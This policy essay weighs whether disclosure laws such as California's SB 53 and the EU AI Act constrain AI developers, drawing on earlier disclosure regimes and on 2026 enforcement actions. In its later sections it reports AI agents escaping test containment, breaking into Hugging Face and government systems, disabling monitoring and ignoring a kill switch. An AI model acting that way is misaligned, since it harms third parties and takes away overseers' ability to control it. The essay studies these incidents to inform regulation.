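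Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, doubted that the grades meant much. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), he examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, mainly in San Diego and New York. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A. In New York, a restaurant's score at one inspection did little to predict its score at the next, so the grade a diner saw on the card was mostly a matter of chance.

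Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) then rechecked the Los Angeles result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. With better data, the 20% fall did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California before grading began, so illness was bound to drop afterwards. Other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, showed the same drop.

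The later study is more convincing on illness because it explains why the original comparison went wrong. It does not prove that the cards had no effect on kitchens. But the cards were among the most cited successes of disclosure, and even under conditions much easier than those for AI, the evidence that they made anyone healthier is now weak.

### Chemical releases and calorie counts

The US Toxics Release Inventory is a closer parallel to AI because the people at risk were the factories' neighbours, who mostly bought nothing from them. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The law required larger factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they released, but it did not limit the releases.

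*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that listed companies in the US Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the government published the first figures in 1989. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the 40 companies with the largest falls in share price later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

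Some of that fall was only in the reported figures. Factories estimated their own releases, and those that used less than a set amount of a chemical did not have to report it. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimated that this cut-off could account for as much as 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared companies' figures with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always appear in the readings. Congress also tightened air pollution law in 1990, so disclosure cannot explain all of the real improvement, though it probably explains some, given how the companies with the largest share price falls behaved.

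Calorie labels had a much smaller effect, even though customers understood the numbers and could have ordered something else. New York City made chain restaurants post calorie counts in 2008. *Calorie Labeling and Food Choices* (Elbel, Kersh and colleagues, 2009) compared 1,156 receipts from adults at fast-food restaurants in poorer parts of New York and in Newark, which had no such rule. About 28% of the New Yorkers who noticed the labels said the numbers had influenced them, but the study found no change in the calories people bought. *Calorie Posting in Chain Restaurants* (Bollinger, Leslie and Sorensen, 2011) did find a drop at Starbucks, but only of 6% per purchase, or roughly 15 calories.

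### Who could use a report about AI

Two books draw opposite lessons from histories like these. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) compares 18 disclosure policies and concludes that they can work if people use the information in decisions they already make and change what they do as a result, and if companies notice and respond. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2014) argues that mandatory disclosure usually fails because most people do not read disclosures, cannot interpret them, and face too many of them to try. It also argues that lawmakers keep choosing mandatory disclosure because it is easy to pass.

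Ben-Shahar and Schneider mainly discuss ordinary people facing unfamiliar decisions, such as a patient signing a consent form. Much of their argument does not apply to system cards, because their important readers are researchers, regulators and rival developers, who are trained to understand such documents and read them repeatedly. Disclosure may work even if only a few dozen such people read the card.

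Fung, Graham and Weil's condition is harder to meet. An AI agent that escapes from a test will mostly hurt people who are not the developer's customers. For example, an OpenAI agent entered the Australian government's Medicare portal, and Australians could not have protected themselves by cancelling their ChatGPT subscriptions. Customers may even prefer the more dangerous model, because the skills that make it dangerous also make it useful. A bank that lets agents into its own systems has reason to care whether they obey instructions, but much less reason to care what an unreleased model does to someone else's network.

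Pressure on developers therefore has to come mostly from people other than their customers. Rival developers sometimes act on what a company discloses. Anthropic searched its old test runs for break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed its case. This is probably the clearest example from 2026 of one company's disclosure changing what another did. But Anthropic ran similar tests, so it had a reason to look. A developer has less reason to respond if the remedy is to train more slowly while competitors carry on.

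That leaves mostly governments to act on what is disclosed. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* gives reasons to doubt that they are ready. Enforcement of SB 53's disclosure duties depends on an attorney general who also handles consumer protection, civil rights and much else. The essay points out that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash, but that does not show that disclosure achieved nothing. Its narrower and stronger argument is that disclosed information disciplines a company only when someone can impose a consequence.

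### Fines measured in minutes

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. At that rate, a developer would take in $1 million in about eight minutes. The revenue figure is unaudited and projects recent sales over a whole year, so actual revenue could be quite different.

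Gallagher made the same objection earlier in the year, when the reported revenue was less than a third as large. The fine does not grow with the company, so it deters less as revenue rises.

The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Three per cent of $65 billion is $1.95 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. The ceiling would be lower for a company growing this fast, because the EU's AI Act uses turnover from the previous financial year. If the company had earned a tenth as much that year, the ceiling would be $195 million, which is about 26 hours of current revenue but 195 times California's maximum for one violation.

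California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws, but as under SB 53, the total penalty could depend far more on how violations are counted than on the amount for each one. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total for the two named defendants would be $400,000. If it instead counted each customer whom OpenAI had misled, and there were a million of them, the total would be $5 billion.

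The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it is seeking court orders that would control how the company develops and tests models. Such orders could do more than a fine because OpenAI could not simply pay and carry on as before. No court has yet ruled on any of these requests.

### What regulators had done by December 2026

Developers have sent confidential reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has acted on them until the office publishes its first yearly summary in 2027. The office's most visible task so far has been to give advice. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that on 18 September Governor Newsom told the office and another agency to recommend changes to state law by 16 November. He wanted developers to report "a range of loss-of-control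 incidents", including break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.

According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the resulting proposals would also require developers to have verified procedures for containing a model and shutting it down, but only the legislature can make the proposals law.

Attorney General Rob Bonta went further, but not quickly. The table shows the number of days from 21 July, when OpenAI publicly said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

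| Step | Date in 2026 | Days after OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom orders agencies to propose changes | 18 September | 59 |
| Bonta announces a subpoena to OpenAI | 30 September | 71 |
| EU confirms its first information requests to leading developers | 9 October | 80 |
| EU sends OpenAI and Anthropic more questions | 6 November | 108 |
| California sues OpenAI | 16 November | 118 |
| California publishes its proposals | 18 November | 120 |

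California's lawsuit came four months after the disclosure, which is fast for a large case against a company. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that it was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. Other attorneys general are investigating. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight.

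Bonta sued OpenAI even though California depends on the AI industry. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that the industry had brought the state $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. That money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. This gives the state a reason to go easy on its developers, but the suit is some evidence that it will not always do so.

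The suit also shows how disclosure can hurt the company that makes it. Bonta's complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that its agents could disable monitoring. The Associated Press reports that he also uses research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Disclosure is supposed to produce accountability in this way, but a rival's lawyer who reads the complaint may advise publishing less such research, especially where no law requires it. Courts could reduce that risk by punishing concealment more heavily than the incidents a company reports promptly.

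OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out" one company, CBS News reports. This may be fair, but it does not address the allegation that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate.

### Incomplete reports in Brussels

The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, including the power to restrict a model's access to the European market. OpenAI and Anthropic first gave it documents voluntarily. According to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

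The replies left questions open, and on 6 November the office asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, explained why in an interview reported by ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said her officials had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

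The officials in this case had read the reports and still could not understand the problem. Officials cannot judge from separate accounts of incidents whether incidents are becoming more common unless they also know how many tests a company runs and how thoroughly it searches the records. Ten incidents in a million runs might mean good control or poor detection. A standard form with those two figures would probably have saved the office a month of correspondence.

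The office may also lack the legal power to act. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers therefore think it does not cover these incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agrees that the rules do not apply during testing, but says they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. That reading makes practical sense, since a research exemption should not protect a company when its research leads to a break-in on someone else's computers, but a court may find that the text does not support it. As of mid-October, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, and Virkkunen said in November that information requests always come first.

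An official of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If so, the disclosure cannot have caused it. Such an investigation can also end without a case.

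### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI changed its behaviour several times in 2026, at some disadvantage to itself. A defender of disclosure could cite this as proof that publicity works, and a sceptic could reply that the company acted on what it already knew. The order of events helps to distinguish between these explanations.

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face discovered before OpenAI did. Outside information mattered because without that discovery OpenAI might have continued for weeks, as it had after earlier warning signs. But no regulator ordered the pause, and OpenAI's engineers had seen for themselves that the test environment's containment had failed.

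The cause of OpenAI's September pause is less clear. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past internet restrictions on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said that it would also pause other training and testing of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. On this account, the company found the problem and acted within days, before the public knew. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* names the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau among the agencies affected. OpenAI found those incidents in a review that began after the Hugging Face incident, so on this account the review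 was partly a response to outside events.

Tom's Hardware also writes that an agent failed to respond to a "kill switch", but does not explain what the switch was. If this is accurate, OpenAI had a good reason to stop even without any pressure.

Three days after that announcement, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given. SB 53 required no public report because OpenAI had not released the model. OpenAI made the decision before the disclosure, so the disclosure cannot have caused it. Of the three cases, this decision is the best evidence for the company's own judgement.

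Still, September was unusual because California was investigating OpenAI and the leaders of rival companies were publicly calling for a slower pace. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) mentions a letter in which a bipartisan group of attorneys general urged Congress to act at once. A manager deciding whether to release an unreliable model knew that another escape would do the company far more harm than it would have in June. Such pressure can work without any order being issued, and nobody outside OpenAI can measure how much it contributed.

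The Australian case shows outside pressure more clearly, but the effect was smaller. OpenAI conceded that it had been too slow to share its findings about the Medicare portal, but only after the prime minister had made the delay public. Reuters notes that OpenAI's new reporting framework promises to favour disclosure "even when significance is uncertain". The prime minister's criticism did not lead to the framework, which OpenAI published on 16 September, a week before he spoke. However, OpenAI had already emailed the Australian agency by then and must have expected questions.

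OpenAI controlled when each of the pauses would end. It said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and the public has no say in that decision. A company with less money, or one closer to losing its lead, might have decided differently with the same knowledge.

### When a quarterly report is too slow

Relying on disclosure means assuming that little will change between when a developer writes a report and when someone acts on it. That assumption could fail if AI systems take over more of AI research, because each improved model would speed up the development of the next. Ziosi and colleagues warn that full automation may cause an "intelligence explosion".

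The next table shows how quickly a report could go out of date. It starts from Fist and colleagues' estimate that cybersecurity capabilities double every five months. The last column assumes, purely for illustration, that automated research makes progress five times faster, so capabilities double every month.

| Age of the information | Typical reason for the delay | Growth at the current pace | Growth at five times the pace |
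|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | A deadline of four business days over a weekend | 3% | 15% |
| 15 days | SB 53's deadline for most critical incidents | 7% | 41% |
| 90 days | A quarterly report | 51% | Nearly 8 times as capable |
| 118 days | From OpenAI's disclosure to California's lawsuit | 71% | About 15 times as capable |

At the current pace of AI progress, a quarterly report is out of date but still usable. At five times that pace, officials would be studying a model that the company had already replaced with a much more capable one. A safety margin that was ample when the developer wrote the report might be gone before anyone read it. The lawsuit figure matters most, because even an instant report achieves little if the response still takes four months.

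Nobody knows whether progress will speed up this much. The fivefold increase is an assumption, and chip shortages or slow experiments could hold progress back. But the objection becomes serious well before research is fully automated, because reports lose value whenever models change faster than officials can respond.

The usual reply is that lawmakers can require faster reporting. ARI, for example, proposes giving developers four business days to report a major change in how far AI automates their research. This answers the complaint about quarterly reports, because developers would report when something important happened rather than on a fixed schedule. It works only if developers track the right quantities and someone can check their figures.

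Transparency does not fix slow government responses, such as Australia's handling of OpenAI's email. California's proposed power to order an immediate shutdown and its proposed cap on AI systems that design their successors would help if officials were on call and had agreed in advance what would justify using either measure.

Lawmakers could also make a pause the default. For most of the trading day, US stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%, and no official has to decide whether the fall is serious enough. A law could require a developer to pause a training run that crossed a trigger, and let the run restart after a regulator reviewed the evidence, or after a fixed number of days if the regulator did nothing. A slow agency would then delay the developer instead of exposing the public to the risk.

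False alarms would be expensive, and a developer that faced a two-week halt every month would have a strong reason to measure less carefully. So the triggers would have to fire rarely, and someone outside the company would have to take the measurements.
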